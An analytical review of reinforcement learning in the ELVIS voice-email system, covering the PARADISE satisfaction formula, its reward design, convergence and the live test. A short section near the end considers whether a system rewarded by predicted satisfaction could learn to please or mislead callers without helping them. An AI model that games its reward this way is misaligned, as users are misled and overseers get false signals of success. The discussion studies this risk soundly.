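The combined average for barge-ins is doubtful. Walker's table gives .08 for system initiative, .09 for mixed initiative and .18 for the two together, but the combined average should lie between .08 and .09. The two smaller figures are consistent with dividing barge-ins by the turns of both speakers, and the larger one with dividing by the caller's turns alone, so the table probably mixes two definitions.

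Ana's score is .27 × 0.42 + .54 × 1 − .09 × 1 + .15 × (−1) = 0.41. Ben's is .27 × (−2.38) + .54 × (−1) − .09 × (−1) + .15 × 1 = −0.94. The formula predicts that Ana will be 0.41 standard deviations more satisfied than the average caller and that Ben will be 0.94 standard deviations less satisfied.

Comp has half the weight of recognition, but it affects the score more than its weight suggests. Callers can only answer yes or no, and because most say yes, the two answers are 2.8 standard deviations apart. Changing Ben's answer from no to yes would raise his score by 0.76, as much as raising his recognition score from .67 to .88.

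Once fitted, the formula was supposed to make surveys unnecessary. But because Comp is one of its terms, someone still has to ask the caller one question after every call, and someone has to listen to the recording to work out the recognition score and the barge-ins. Only the share of rejections comes straight from the log, and its weight makes the least sense of the four.

### Why do rejections earn points?

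PARADISE subtracts rejections as a cost, but the 2000 formula adds them to the score. Ben gains .15 because ELVIS told him more often than usual that it had not understood, while Ana loses .15 because it never told her that. Other things equal, one standard deviation more rejections raises the score as much as improving recognition by .15 / .54 = .28 of a standard deviation. For Ben, that would mean raising his recognition score from .67 to about .71.

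Fromer's formula gives rejections a weight of +.20. Fromer calls this weight nonintuitive and offers two possible explanations. Rejections may trade off against other factors in the formula, or they may work more like help messages in this application. The thesis leaves the question to future work.

The trade-off can be made precise. With just two predictors, rejections (R) and recognition (M), and satisfaction (S) as the outcome, the standardised weight on rejections is

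$$\beta_R = \frac{r_{RS} - r_{RM}\,r_{MS}}{1 - r_{RM}^2}$$

where each $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the two measures in its subscript. Suppose that rejections go with lower satisfaction ($r_{RS}$ = −.20), that good recognition goes with higher satisfaction ($r_{MS}$ = .55), and that calls with many rejections usually have poor recognition ($r_{RM}$ = −.60). These numbers are invented. The weight on rejections is then (−.20 + .33) / .64, or about +.20, even though callers who hear more rejections are less satisfied on average. Given how poor recognition usually is in such calls, one would expect satisfaction to be .33 lower. It is only .20 lower, and the regression credits the difference to rejections.

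The real correlations may well look like this. ELVIS rejected .08 of utterances under mixed initiative and .04 under system initiative, and callers were less satisfied with mixed initiative (25.0 against 28.9). If the predictors in a formula are uncorrelated, the squares of its standardised weights add up to R-squared. The squares of Fromer's published weights add up to .59, but R-squared is .37, so some of the predictors must be correlated, and their contributions must partly cancel out. This is clearly true of elapsed time and system turns, and it may be true of others.

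The positive weight on rejections could also plausibly reflect what callers experience. In one call of 20 utterances, ELVIS might understand 16 and reject four. In another, it might understand 16 but misinterpret four and act on them, perhaps by opening the wrong sender's messages. If a rejected utterance counts as zero, both calls have a recognition score of .80. After a rejection, the caller has to repeat the utterance, but after a misunderstanding, the caller may hear a wrong message and have to say "Cancel" and start again. Callers could reasonably prefer the call with the rejections. On this reading, the positive weight means that ELVIS does better to reject an utterance it has not understood than to guess wrong.

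Whether the formula works this way depends on how rejected utterances count toward the recognition score, which Walker doesn't specify. If they count as zero, then turning one understood utterance out of 20 into a rejection lowers the recognition score by .05. With the standard deviations assumed for Ana and Ben, that lowers the call's overall score by .18, while the extra rejection adds .15. A needless rejection would then reduce the overall score by only .03. If rejected utterances are left out of the average, the recognition score need not fall, and the overall score can rise by the full .15. Fromer's thesis describes the recognition score as a plain average and doesn't mention how it treats rejections.

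ELVIS's prompts give some support to Fromer's other suggestion. When ELVIS failed to recognise "Sender" under system initiative, it repeated the three ways of selecting messages, which could have helped a caller who was unsure of the options. But under mixed initiative, one of its rejection prompts only asked what the caller wanted to do with the messages. Help messages and timeout prompts also told callers what they could say, yet neither appears in any of the four formulas. This somewhat weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because callers tend to hear those prompts when they are already lost.

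Rejections are also missing from the first two formulas, which come from the initiative experiments alone, and appear only in the two that include the MIT students' calls. The smaller sets may have had too few calls to reveal their effect. Judging by the precision of Fromer's estimate, a weight of .20 would have been on the edge of significance in the 108 calls of the 1998 paper. Combining callers with different preparation could also have produced or enlarged the weight.

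The papers do not report the figures that would help to choose between these explanations, such as the correlation between rejections and satisfaction, or the fit of a formula that counts misunderstandings separately. ELVIS accepted an utterance only if the recogniser's confidence reached a fixed threshold. Varying that threshold would have tested directly whether callers preferred more rejections or more mistakes.

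## How did the formula become a reward?

The fitted formula gives a whole call one score, but ELVIS had to choose strategies at several points within it. The researchers therefore needed a way to credit each choice with its effect on the score. In their 1998 paper on learning, Walker and colleagues described a method that works backwards from the end of the call, and Walker used it again in 2000.

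### From the end of the call to the beginning

The procedure has six steps.

1. Apply the formula to the measures of each recorded call, so that a single score replaces them all.
2. Treat that score as the utility of the call's final state. Every call gets a final state of its own, so two calls that end in the same way can still have different scores.
3. Set the reward for every earlier state to zero.
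4. Count how often each strategy led from one state to another, and use the proportions as probabilities.
5. Calculate the utility of each strategy in each state from the utilities of the states that follow. Repeat this until the values hardly change.
6. In each state, pick the strategy with the highest utility.

Step 5 turns the earlier equation for utility into an instruction:

$$U_{n+1}(a,S_i) = R(S_i) + \sum_j M^a_{ij}\,\max_{a'} U_n(a',S_j)$$

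Here $n$ counts the rounds, $R(S_i)$ is the reward for being in state $S_i$, and $M^a_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that strategy $a$ leads from state $S_i$ to state $S_j$.

These probabilities had to come from real calls, because nobody could predict when the recogniser would fail or a caller would ask for help. Fromer's logs contain several patterns that would have been hard to guess. When several messages matched, callers were silent long enough to trigger a timeout prompt eight times as often under Read-Summary-Only as under Read-Choice-Prompt, which tells them what to say. ELVIS also rejected callers' speech three times as often under Read-First and Read-Choice-Prompt as under Read-Summary-Only, a difference Fromer could not explain.

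An invented example shows how the scores propagate backwards. Ten callers using system initiative ask for Kim's messages. ELVIS answers five of them with Read-First, and four find the message they want. It answers the other five with Read-Summary-Only, and three find it. The calls in which the caller finds the message score .4 on average, and the others −.6. All utilities start at zero.

| Round | Message found | Caller lost | Read-First | Read-Summary-Only | System initiative |
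|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .4 | −.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | .4 | −.6 | .2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .4 | −.6 | .2 | 0 | .2 |

In the first round, only the states just before the end of a call get a value. In the second, Read-First gets .8 × .4 + .2 × (−.6) = .2, and Read-Summary-Only gets .6 × .4 + .4 × (−.6) = 0. In the third, the choice of initiative at the start of the call gets the better of these two values. A fourth round changes no values, so the calculation stops.

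The ten calls have an average score of .1, but system initiative gets a utility of .2 because the equation assumes that ELVIS will use the better reading strategy from then on. If initiative had been the only choice in the call, the utility of each style would have been the average score of the calls that used it.

In real calls, people return to the main menu repeatedly, so the values approach their limits gradually. After trying several thresholds, Walker and colleagues stopped the calculation when the change from one round to the next fell below 5% of the range of the scores, which was .1 in Fromer's data. The remaining error can be larger than the last change. If each change is 80% as large as the one before and the last was .09, the changes still to come add up to .09 × .8 / (1 − .8) = .36. Some of the published differences between strategies are smaller than .1, so the order of closely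 matched strategies could depend on when the calculation stopped, unless the remaining errors cancel out.

### Why the papers call it Q-learning

Both papers by Walker call this procedure Q-learning, but the name usually refers to something else. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule that Watkins introduced under that name in 1989. In the notation used above, it becomes:

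$$U_{\text{new}}(a,S_i) = (1-\alpha)\,U_{\text{old}}(a,S_i) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,\max_{a'} U_{\text{old}}(a',S_j)\,\big]$$

After every step, this rule moves the old estimate a little towards the outcome just observed, which consists of the reward $r$ and the next state $S_j$. The size of the adjustment is set by $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The rule is *model-free*, meaning that it needs no transition probabilities. The ELVIS procedure is *value iteration* on an estimated model. It first estimates the transition probabilities and then averages over all the possible next states.

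Fromer's thesis uses the same terminology as Walker and calls Watkins's kind of rule "temporal difference Q-learning". Fromer also compares "Q-learning" with adaptive dynamic programming and finds almost identical results. These results don't independently confirm each other, because both methods solve the same equations. The methods differ in whether they store a value for each state or for each strategy in each state.

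Estimating a model made sense because Watkins's Q-learning rule changes only the value of the step just taken, so it needs a great deal of experience, and human callers are expensive. Kaelbling and colleagues report that in a maze with 3,277 states, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to find the best route, while a model-based method called prioritized sweeping needed 28,000. Walker's 219 training calls contained only about 4,400 caller turns.

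*Certainty equivalence* means solving an estimated model as though it were correct. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes it as probably the simplest model-based method and estimates the probabilities from counts, as in step 4. A more recent textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), recommends it as a baseline that is often hard to beat. However, the method ignores how much evidence supports each estimate. It treats a strategy that led to a finished errand in three uses out of four the same as one that did so in 300 out of 400. Choosing the highest utility then favours strategies that were lucky in a few calls.

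The learning was also *off-line*, meaning that the researchers collected all the calls before calculating the policy. ELVIS therefore did not use better strategies more often during training as the evidence for them grew. Kaelbling and colleagues object that a sharp division between learning and acting is arbitrary, and that a policy learned this way can become poor without anyone noticing if conditions change. Walker hoped that ELVIS could eventually learn during calls, but this would require a way to calculate or approximate the score automatically.

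### When different choices lead to the same state

The equation uses only a call's current state, which causes trouble when calls that began differently reach the same state. In Fromer's example, the shared state leads equally often to values of .9 and −.3, so that state and both choices leading to it have a value of .3.

In this example, b and c are the two choices, and d is the state they share. These figures come from 20 hypothetical calls, ten through b and ten through c, and most of the good endings followed b. The table compares the utilities when the two routes share d with those when each route has its own copy of d.

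| Choice | Calls ending at .9 | Calls ending at −.3 | Utility, shared state | Utility, separate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 8 | 2 | .30 | .66 |
| c | 2 | 8 | .30 | −.06 |

When the choices lead to the same state, the algorithm cannot distinguish them, however many calls the researchers collect. Fromer's method, *strategy branching*, records past strategies. It splits state d into "d after b" and "d after c", which restores the difference of .72.

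Branching requires more calls because it divides them among more states. Recording which of three reading strategies and three summary strategies the agent used turns one late state into nine, not counting the states for callers who have not yet asked for a summary. Fromer also separated states by the type of prompt, because a caller who has just heard a timeout prompt is in a different situation from one who has just arrived.

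Walker's smaller set of states records only the initiative style, so a reading strategy could get credit mainly by changing which state came next. Suppose Read-First leads to a finished errand 80% of the time and Read-Summary-Only 70%, and the state with the finished errand has a utility .3 higher than the alternative. The utilities of the two strategies then differ by .1 × .3 = .03. If Read-First also made callers easier to understand for the rest of the call, their final scores would rise, but most of that gain would be spread over all three reading strategies because they share states.

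The researchers could also have kept the information without adding states by crediting each choice with the average final score of the calls in which ELVIS made it. In the example with 20 calls, this gives .66 for b and −.06 for c. This method ignores the possibility of choosing better strategies later in the call, but ELVIS kept the same strategies for a whole call anyway.

A state can also be wrong, since ELVIS sometimes misrecognized what the caller wanted. Methods designed for this problem usually track the probability of each possible state, which makes the calculation much harder. Fromer argued that ordinary methods, which treat the recorded state as correct, were enough because the formula includes recognition accuracy and rejections, so recognition errors affect the reward. ELVIS can therefore learn which strategies lead to these errors, but during a call it still has to act on what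 it recognized, even if that is wrong.

### Paying for each step

With only a final reward, the algorithm has to work back through everything that happened after a choice to judge whether it was good or bad. Fromer therefore also tried a *local reward*, which gives each state its own value. If a strategy immediately makes callers easier to understand, the states it leads to receive higher rewards, and the algorithm can detect the benefit even if the calls later reach the same states.

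Fromer could not use the full formula for this reward because ELVIS had no automatic way to measure the elapsed time in each state. She used the second formula, which was fitted only to measures available for each state. It combined recognition, system turns, rejections and task completion, and accounted for 35% of the variation in satisfaction, slightly less than the full formula. Fromer calculated a score for every visit to a state and used the average over all visits as that state's reward.

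Callers had rated whole calls but not individual states, so Fromer took the weights from the whole-call ratings. In the PARADISE paper, Walker and colleagues had already proposed scoring parts of a dialogue with weights from whole dialogues. They acknowledged that this assumes the same factors matter in a part as in the whole, and that researchers should test the assumption. It could easily fail. For example, a misunderstanding might hardly bother a caller who is browsing but ruin the call for someone who needs a phone number.

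The local rewards also change what the agent maximises. The equation adds every state's reward to the final score without discounting, so the number of steps matters. In an invented example, one strategy leads through three states to a final score of .5, and another leads through eight states to a final score of .3. If each state has a reward of .1, the first strategy gets .3 + .5 = .8 and the second gets .8 + .3 = 1.1, so the algorithm selects the longer call despite its lower final score. If each state has a reward of −.1 instead, each extra step lowers the total, and the strategies get .2 and −.5.

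Kaelbling and colleagues note that Q-learning works without discounting if the best policy is sure to reach an end state that earns no further reward. A call reaches such a state when the caller hangs up. The totals therefore stay finite, but the strategy with the highest total may not lead to the highest final score.

Fromer's results suggest that the local rewards did outweigh the final scores. A threshold of .1 was 5% of the range of final scores, so that range was about 2. The scores are sums of z scores, so they average about zero, and the best must have been below 2. Without local rewards, no utility could exceed the best final score, but with them one reached 4.285, so more than half of it must have come from local rewards. This was the utility of Read-Choice-Prompt after the caller had finished both errands, when every further state still earned credit for the completed task.

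The local rewards also moved Read-Choice-Prompt from last place to first among the reading strategies once the caller had finished at least one errand. This could be because that strategy involves an extra exchange, or because its prompts made callers easier to understand. The thesis doesn't separate the two effects.

Fromer considered the results with local rewards more reliable because more of the utilities had settled by the end of training, but a value can settle quickly and still measure the wrong thing. Rewarding *changes* in a running score would have avoided the problem with length while still giving the agent early feedback. If the running score goes from 0 to .2, then to .1 and finally to .5, the rewards are .2, −.1 and .4. They add up to .5, the same total as for a call that goes from 0 to .5 in one step, so the agent could not get more reward by taking longer.

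In 2000, Walker kept the local rewards at zero, so the final score was the only objective. Walker suggested that nonzero local rewards might have let ELVIS learn the best policy from fewer calls.

### What changes when a prediction replaces the rating

Every training call was supposed to end with a satisfaction survey, so the researchers could have used the survey score itself as the final reward. They used the formula's prediction of it instead. For any strategy, the average rating is the average prediction plus the average error:

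$$\text{average rating} = \text{average prediction} + \text{average error}$$

The learning algorithm received only the formula's prediction of user satisfaction. Errors in the prediction don't bias the comparison between strategies if the average error is the same for each one. But if callers consistently like one strategy more than the formula predicts, its reward leaves out the difference.

A strategy can affect its reward only through the measures in the formula. Walker's version contains perceived completion, recognition, barge-ins and rejections, but no measure of length. Summarize-Both takes longer to hear than the other summaries, so if callers found it tedious but listened to the end, their ratings could fall while the predictions stayed the same. Read-First may begin with a message the caller doesn't want. This affects the prediction if the caller interrupts, but not if the caller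 waits and gets annoyed.

A strategy can also earn credit for improving a measure in the formula that only happened to accompany satisfaction in the training calls. The positive weight on rejections is the most worrying example, because a strategy that led to more rejections would gain points, all else being equal.

The formula did not capture about three fifths of the variation in ratings (61% with the 2000 version), so the algorithm never received it. Losing much of this variation probably did no harm, because some callers give high marks to everything and others are hard to please. If several generous callers happen to get the same strategy, its average rating rises for reasons unrelated to ELVIS. The formula removes most of this noise by giving two calls with the same measures the same score, whoever made them.

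If a strategy affects satisfaction only through the measures in the formula, the predictions show the same average difference between strategies as the ratings do, but vary less from call to call. Their standard deviation is about √0.39 = .62 times that of the ratings. With 54 calls for each of two strategies, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between their averages is about .12 standard deviations of the ratings when using predictions and .19 when using ratings. Researchers using ratings would need about 138 calls per strategy to achieve the same precision. The true advantage of predictions is somewhat smaller, because the researchers had to estimate the weights from the same calls.

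Because the predictions have 62% of the noise in the ratings, they give a clearer comparison between strategies only if the measures capture more than about 62% of a strategy's effect. If the measures capture only half of it, the predictions show half the real difference, which is harder to detect, even with less noise, than the full difference in the ratings.

Collecting more calls may not help if a strategy's measured and unmeasured effects on satisfaction are opposed. Suppose a strategy raises satisfaction by .2 through better recognition but lowers it by .3 through tedium, which the formula doesn't measure. Callers are .1 less satisfied overall, but the formula predicts that they are .2 more satisfied, and more calls would only make that wrong result look more certain. The researchers could have looked for such cases by comparing the average error between strategies, or by adding the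 strategy to the regression as a predictor. The published formulas contain no term for the strategy, and the papers report no comparison of the errors.

Walker suggests that predicting satisfaction could also help after the first experiment, because without the need for surveys, a system might be able to calculate its own reward and keep learning from ordinary calls. ELVIS could not yet do this because its formula relied on hand-checked measures and callers' own reports. Fromer proposed replacing the hand-checked recognition score with the recogniser's own confidence, which correlated strongly with it, and refitting the formula. This would make the reward automatic, but it could also introduce a new error, because a recogniser can assign high confidence to a wrong result. A strategy that led to more of these mistakes would then look better than it was.

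## Which strategies did ELVIS learn, and why those?

The researchers analysed the ELVIS calls several times, and system initiative did better than mixed initiative each time. Their results differed on how ELVIS should read and summarise messages. The version that Walker eventually tested on new callers combined system initiative with Read-First and Summarize-System, but the training calls firmly support only the choice of system initiative.

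### Why system initiative won

The table gives the utility of each initiative style at the end of training.

| Analysis | Reward | System initiative | Mixed initiative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues, 1998 | Final only | .249 | −.174 | .423 |
| Fromer | Final only | .247 | −.252 | .499 |
| Fromer | Final and local | −1.291 | −2.338 | 1.047 |

Walker reached the same choice in 2000 but did not report the utilities. Only the differences between utilities are meaningful. The last row uses local rewards, which put it on a different scale, so its larger difference is not stronger evidence.

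With 54 calls per style, chance alone would typically shift a final-reward difference by about .12. If each person's three calls were so alike that they counted as one, the figure would be about .20. The observed differences are two to four times as large as that. System initiative also had the higher utility at every point in Fromer's tables, which give the utilities after every fifth call.

Most of its advantage came from speech recognition. The 1998 formula has only three terms, so we can estimate what each contributed. We assume a standard deviation of .15 for the recognition score, as for Ana and Ben, and an invented one of 120 seconds for call length.

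- ELVIS understood more under system initiative (.88 against .72), which is worth .47 × .16 / .15 = .50.
- More callers reported success (.83 against .78), which adds .21 × .05 / .40 = .03.
- Calls lasted 39 seconds longer, which costs .15 × 39 / 120 = .05.

The total is .48, close to the learned difference of .42. System initiative won even though its callers needed about 26 turns per call instead of 18.

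ELVIS was worst at recognizing full requests such as "Read my messages from Kim", which were the main attraction of mixed initiative. *What Can I Say?* reports that under mixed initiative, ELVIS recognized requests to read messages only 63% of the time and got the sender's name wrong 43% of the time. It recognized requests to go through messages in order 81% of the time. Under system initiative, it recognized 76% of selections by sender, 78% by subject and 82% by position.

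The researchers had expected callers to learn how to use mixed initiative and to prefer it by the third call. They were partly right that callers would learn to use it.

| | First call | Second call | Third call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, system initiative | .88 | .87 | .92 |
| Recognition, mixed initiative | .68 | .74 | .76 |
| Seconds, system initiative | 321.7 | 345.9 | 318.2 |
| Seconds, mixed initiative | 332.6 | 302.8 | 232.8 |

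By the third call, mixed initiative was 85 seconds faster than system initiative. But its average satisfaction stayed between 22.7 and 24.4 across the three calls, below the 27.2 for system initiative on the first call. Callers using system initiative interrupted ELVIS more with each call (3.55, 4.61 and 7.33 times), while callers using mixed initiative interrupted it less (4.17, 3.89 and 2.6). Walker and colleagues suggest that the first group was gaining confidence and the second was losing it. The states used for learning did not record how many times a person had called before, so the policy had to be the same for a first call and a third.

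Walker and colleagues had found the same result without reinforcement learning in the 1997 trial, when they averaged the formula's scores for each style and system initiative scored higher. The odd positive weight on rejections in the later formulas does not explain the result, because ELVIS rejected more speech under mixed initiative, so the weight favoured that style. Oria and Koskinen also chose a system-driven style over mixed initiative, without a fitted reward, for the multilingual voice email program they describe in *E-mail goes mobile* (2002).

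### Where the analyses disagree

The analyses do not agree on a reading strategy or a summary strategy.

| Analysis | Best reading strategy | Best summary strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues, 1998 | Read-First | Summarize-System |
| Fromer, final reward only | Read-Summary-Only | Summarize-System |
| Fromer, with local rewards | Read-First until the caller finishes an errand, then Read-Choice-Prompt | Summarize-Both |
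| Walker, 2000 | Read-First | Summarize-Both until the caller finishes an errand, then Summarize-System |

The next table gives the utilities behind the first three rows. The 1998 paper prints them only for callers who had finished one errand, and reports that the other phases imply the same policy. Columns 0, 1 and 2 give Fromer's values for callers who had finished that many errands.

| Strategy | 1998 paper | Final only: 0 | 1 | 2 | With local: 0 | 1 | 2 |
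|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-First | .21 | .184 | .209 | .217 | 2.767 | 2.200 | 2.759 |
| Read-Summary-Only | .08 | .239 | .224 | .220 | 2.478 | 1.851 | 3.383 |
| Read-Choice-Prompt | .07 | .073 | .040 | .037 | 1.919 | 2.394 | 4.285 |
| Summarize-System | .162 | .115 | .225 | .256 | 1.542 | 3.497 | 2.205 |
| Summarize-Both | .09 | .101 | .088 | .032 | 1.709 | 3.547 | 2.491 |
| Summarize-Choice-Prompt | −.03 | .010 | .088 | .178 | .321 | 2.751 | 2.080 |

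Fromer's thesis ranks two strategies inconsistently. With local rewards and no errand finished, its list of preferences puts Read-First first, Read-Choice-Prompt second and Read-Summary-Only third, but the utilities reverse the last two. The detailed tables in the appendix match the utilities.

The 1998 paper and the thesis compared these strategies using the same 124 calls, so differences between callers cannot explain why the best reading strategy differs between the two. For callers who had finished one errand, Read-First has almost the same utility in both (.21 and .209). The disagreement comes from Read-Summary-Only, whose utility is .08 in the paper and .224 in the thesis.

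The change of formula partly explains this. Fromer's formula penalises elapsed time more than twice as heavily as the 1998 formula (.34 against .15), and the version with Read-Summary-Only had the shortest calls, at 312 seconds against 345 for the version with Read-First. It also had slightly more rejections, which raise the score under Fromer's formula. But the Read-First version had better recognition (.88 against .83), and more of its callers reported success (.89 against .77). With plausible standard deviations, the Read-First version's advantage in average score shrinks from about .18 under the 1998 formula to about .15 under Fromer's, so the new formula probably doesn't reverse the ranking.

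Fromer's more detailed states may account for some of the rest. Walker and colleagues warn in the 1998 paper that the results depend on the states, but they describe theirs less fully than Fromer does.

Walker's 2000 formula did not include call length. This could explain why Summarize-Both did better at the start of a call in that analysis, because the version that used it had the longest calls, at 370 seconds. Fromer's local rewards also favoured Summarize-Both, but they could favour a strategy because it added steps to a call.

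### Differences too small to interpret

Differences below the stopping threshold of .1 are hard to interpret. In Fromer's results with only a final reward, these include all three of Read-Summary-Only's leads over Read-First (.055, .015 and .003). They also include Summarize-System's leads of .014 over Summarize-Both before the first errand and .078 over Summarize-Choice-Prompt after both errands. In the 1998 paper, Summarize-System leads Summarize-Both by only .072. With local rewards, Summarize-Both leads Summarize-System by .05 after the caller has finished one errand.

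Chance is an even bigger problem. If the 124 calls were divided equally among three versions of ELVIS, about 41 each, the standard error of the difference between two versions' average scores would be about .13. Without local rewards, no winning reading or summary strategy leads the runner-up by more than .137, or about one standard error. This estimate is rough because each student tried several versions, which should reduce the noise from personal differences, but the utilities for each phase rest on only some of the calls.

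The tasks gave callers few chances to hear a reading strategy, because ELVIS used one only when several messages matched a request. In each of the three main calls, the obvious request matched two messages for one errand and a single message for the other. When Susan asked for Lee's messages, for example, every version of ELVIS immediately read the only one. A caller who made no mistakes might therefore hear the reading strategy only once. The utilities for callers who had finished both errands come from people who kept asking for messages afterward.

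### How late the rankings formed

Fromer's tables show that many of the rankings changed near the end of training. With only a final reward, Summarize-System ranked first in all three phases after the full 124 calls, but in none of them after 100.

| Errands finished | Leader after 100 calls | Summarize-System after 100 calls | Summarize-System after 124 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Summarize-Both, .183 | .099 | .115 |
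| 1 | Summarize-Choice-Prompt, .234 | .212 | .225 |
| 2 | Summarize-Choice-Prompt, .307 | .258 | .256 |

Summarize-System hardly moved in those last 24 calls and came out ahead because the other strategies fell. After 115 calls, Summarize-Both was still the leading strategy for the point in the dialogue before the first errand. Walker's 2000 policy, which starts with Summarize-Both, is therefore close to what Fromer would have found by stopping slightly earlier.

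The reading strategies were also unstable. Read-First's utility before the first errand was .432 after ten calls, .074 after 75 and .184 at the end. It ranked last after 75 calls and passed Read-Choice-Prompt only between the 100th and 105th calls. Over those same five calls, the utility of Read-Summary-Only for callers who had finished one errand fell from .312 to .243, a drop more than four times its final lead over Read-First.

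Fromer used a *ratio test* to judge which utilities had converged. The test compares each change in a utility with the change before it. If a utility changes by .04, then .02, then .01, each change is half the previous one, and the value is approaching a limit. Because real calls are noisy, Fromer counted a utility as converged if the ratio was below 1 in at least half of the last third of the comparisons.

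Both initiative styles passed, with and without local rewards. Without local rewards, five of the nine summary utilities passed, but only two of the nine reading utilities did, both for Read-Summary-Only. With local rewards, 17 of these 18 reading and summary utilities passed, which is why Fromer trusted those results most.

But the test is easy to pass. A utility that changed at random would pass about half the time, because that is how often each change would be smaller than the last. Summarize-Choice-Prompt passed before the first errand, although its utility fell from .133 to .010 over the last 14 calls.

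Walker wrote in 2000 that the policy had converged for initiative and reading but not yet for summaries. Fromer's results support this for initiative, but they suggest that more calls could still have changed the order of the reading strategies.

### Why Read-First and Summarize-System?

Walker and colleagues explained ELVIS's choice of Read-First by barge-in, since a caller who can interrupt an unwanted message loses little. Walker added that the result might have been different if callers could not interrupt. The explanation is sensible, but the call records do not clearly support it. If callers often cut off an unwanted first message, there should be more interruptions with Read-First than with Read-Summary-Only, which had no first message to cut off. Callers interrupted an average of 2.69 times per call in both versions. These averages cover the whole call, so callers may have interrupted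 other prompts instead.

The test inboxes suggest another reason. When a caller chose messages by subject, the first match tended to be the one needed:

- For "meeting today", Kim's message with the time and room came before one from Dana about someone who could not attend.
- For "call tomorrow", Noah's extension number came before Owen's reminder about a conference call.
- For "message", Caroline's phone number came before a question about the department picnic.

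In these cases, Read-First would give callers the answer without another command. Callers who chose by sender would have needed another command, because the message they needed was the second from Kim, from Noah and from Dana. But only Susan's instructions named the sender, so callers had good reason to choose by subject in the other two calls. Some of Read-First's success may therefore have come from the order of the messages, which would be less convenient in a real inbox.

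Walker and colleagues explained that Summarize-System succeeded because it spares the caller an extra question. Walker also explained that starting with Summarize-Both makes sense because callers benefit from complete information at the beginning. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results, and the experiments did not test them.

Callers' reasons for requesting summaries make the results harder to interpret. In the experiment on initiative, callers asked for an average of 1.4 summaries per call, and some asked for five. *What Can I Say?* reports that the callers who requested the most were often recovering from errors. When ELVIS misunderstood a sender or subject, they asked for another summary to check that they had the name right. Satisfaction fell as the number of summaries rose.

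If the students did the same, a large share of the summary requests would have come from calls that were already going badly. This could have hurt Summarize-Choice-Prompt most, because its version of ELVIS had the poorest recognition. It could also explain why, in Fromer's results before the first errand, Read-Summary-Only was the best reading strategy but Summarize-Choice-Prompt was the worst summary strategy, even though the students apparently heard the two together in the same calls.

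### What the learned agent sounded like

Walker changed the learned policy before testing it because the policy switched from Summarize-Both to Summarize-System based on task progress, which ELVIS could not track in ordinary use. Summarize-System had the highest average utility over the whole call and was only slightly behind at the start, so Walker used it throughout. Walker acknowledged that the tested policy might not be the best one.

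If Susan called this version, ELVIS would ask her one question at a time to find Kim's messages, then start reading the one about Antonio without being asked. If she wanted a summary of the inbox, it would give the number of messages from Michael, Kim, Lee and Dana, but not their subjects.

It would never ask her which kind of summary she wanted or teach her the words for picking a message from a list.

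### Better service or a better impression?

A system that learns from predicted satisfaction could, in principle, learn to please callers without helping them. ELVIS had little chance to do this because its designers wrote all of its prompts. None of its strategies flattered callers, asked them for a good rating or played down a mistake. Its friendliest line, the farewell "Bye and don't be lonely", was the same under every strategy. Its choices affected how callers found their messages and what ELVIS told them about those messages. System initiative won mainly because ELVIS understood callers better with it.

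System initiative may also have made the system seem faster. In the 1997 trial, callers were more likely to find the pace of mixed initiative too slow, although their calls did not take significantly longer. Walker and colleagues suggested that system initiative kept callers busy with small questions, so they spent less of the call waiting. The formulas don't measure how fast a call felt. But because recognition was also better under system initiative, its weight in the regression may partly reflect callers' satisfaction with the livelier pace.

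The reward also depended on whether callers believed they had succeeded. In both experiments, the version whose strategies Walker later adopted scored highest on this measure but not on kappa, the objective measure of success.

| Version | Callers who reported success | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| System initiative | .83 | .81 |
| Mixed initiative | .78 | .83 |
| Read-First with Summarize-System | .89 | .81 |
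| Read-Summary-Only with Summarize-Choice-Prompt | .77 | .74 |
| Read-Choice-Prompt with Summarize-Both | .84 | .84 |

These differences are small, and Walker and colleagues found no significant difference in kappa between the initiative styles. The apparent error in the answer key also makes kappa less reliable. The figures therefore do not show that ELVIS misled users, though the formula would have rewarded a strategy that misled them.

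## Were callers more satisfied with the learned strategy?

Walker tested the learned strategy on six people who had never used ELVIS. They made three calls each and gave them an average rating of 31.7, compared with 27.5 for the training calls, a statistically significant difference (F = 4.07, p = .047). No other live test exists, because Walker and colleagues in 1998 and Fromer in the thesis calculated policies from recorded calls without trying them on new callers. The learned strategy probably explains only part of the gain, and the fitted formula explains almost none of it.

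### The version they called

The six callers did the same tasks and filled in the same survey as the training callers. Their version of ELVIS used system initiative, Read-First and Summarize-System throughout, whereas the learned policy switched from Summarize-Both to Summarize-System depending on task progress.

Walker suggested that ELVIS could keep the switch by recording whether it had already given a summary, then using the full version the first time and the shorter one afterwards. This would have meant learning again with different states, so Walker left it for later.

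Dropping the switch also made the tested policy identical to a version that callers had already used in training, so the test repeated that version with new people. If each of the students' three versions paired one reading strategy with one summary strategy, as Fromer's table suggests, about 31 of their 93 main calls used the tested combination. The training data included more calls with that version than the test did.

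### What else changed

The table compares the test with three sets of training calls. The fourth column covers the students' calls with the tested combination.

| Average per call | All training calls | System initiative only | Tested combination in training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 27.5 | 28.9 | about 30.2 | 31.7 |
| Callers reporting success | .85 | .87 | .89 | .94 |
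| Recognition score | .82 | .88 | .88 | .81 |
| Length in seconds | 311.6 | 339.1 | 344.5 | 368.5 |
| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| Barge-ins | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Barge-ins per caller turn | .18 | .17 | .14 | .30 |
| Rejections | 1.1 | .9 | .8 | 1.4 |
| Requests for help | .66 | .67 | .63 | 1.11 |

Three of these figures are estimates. The barge-in shares of .17 and .14 are average barge-ins divided by average turns. The satisfaction figure of 30.2 is Fromer's printed 28.86 plus 1.3, because Walker's averages for both initiative styles are about 1.3 points higher than Fromer's figures imply. Walker probably converted the answers into points differently.

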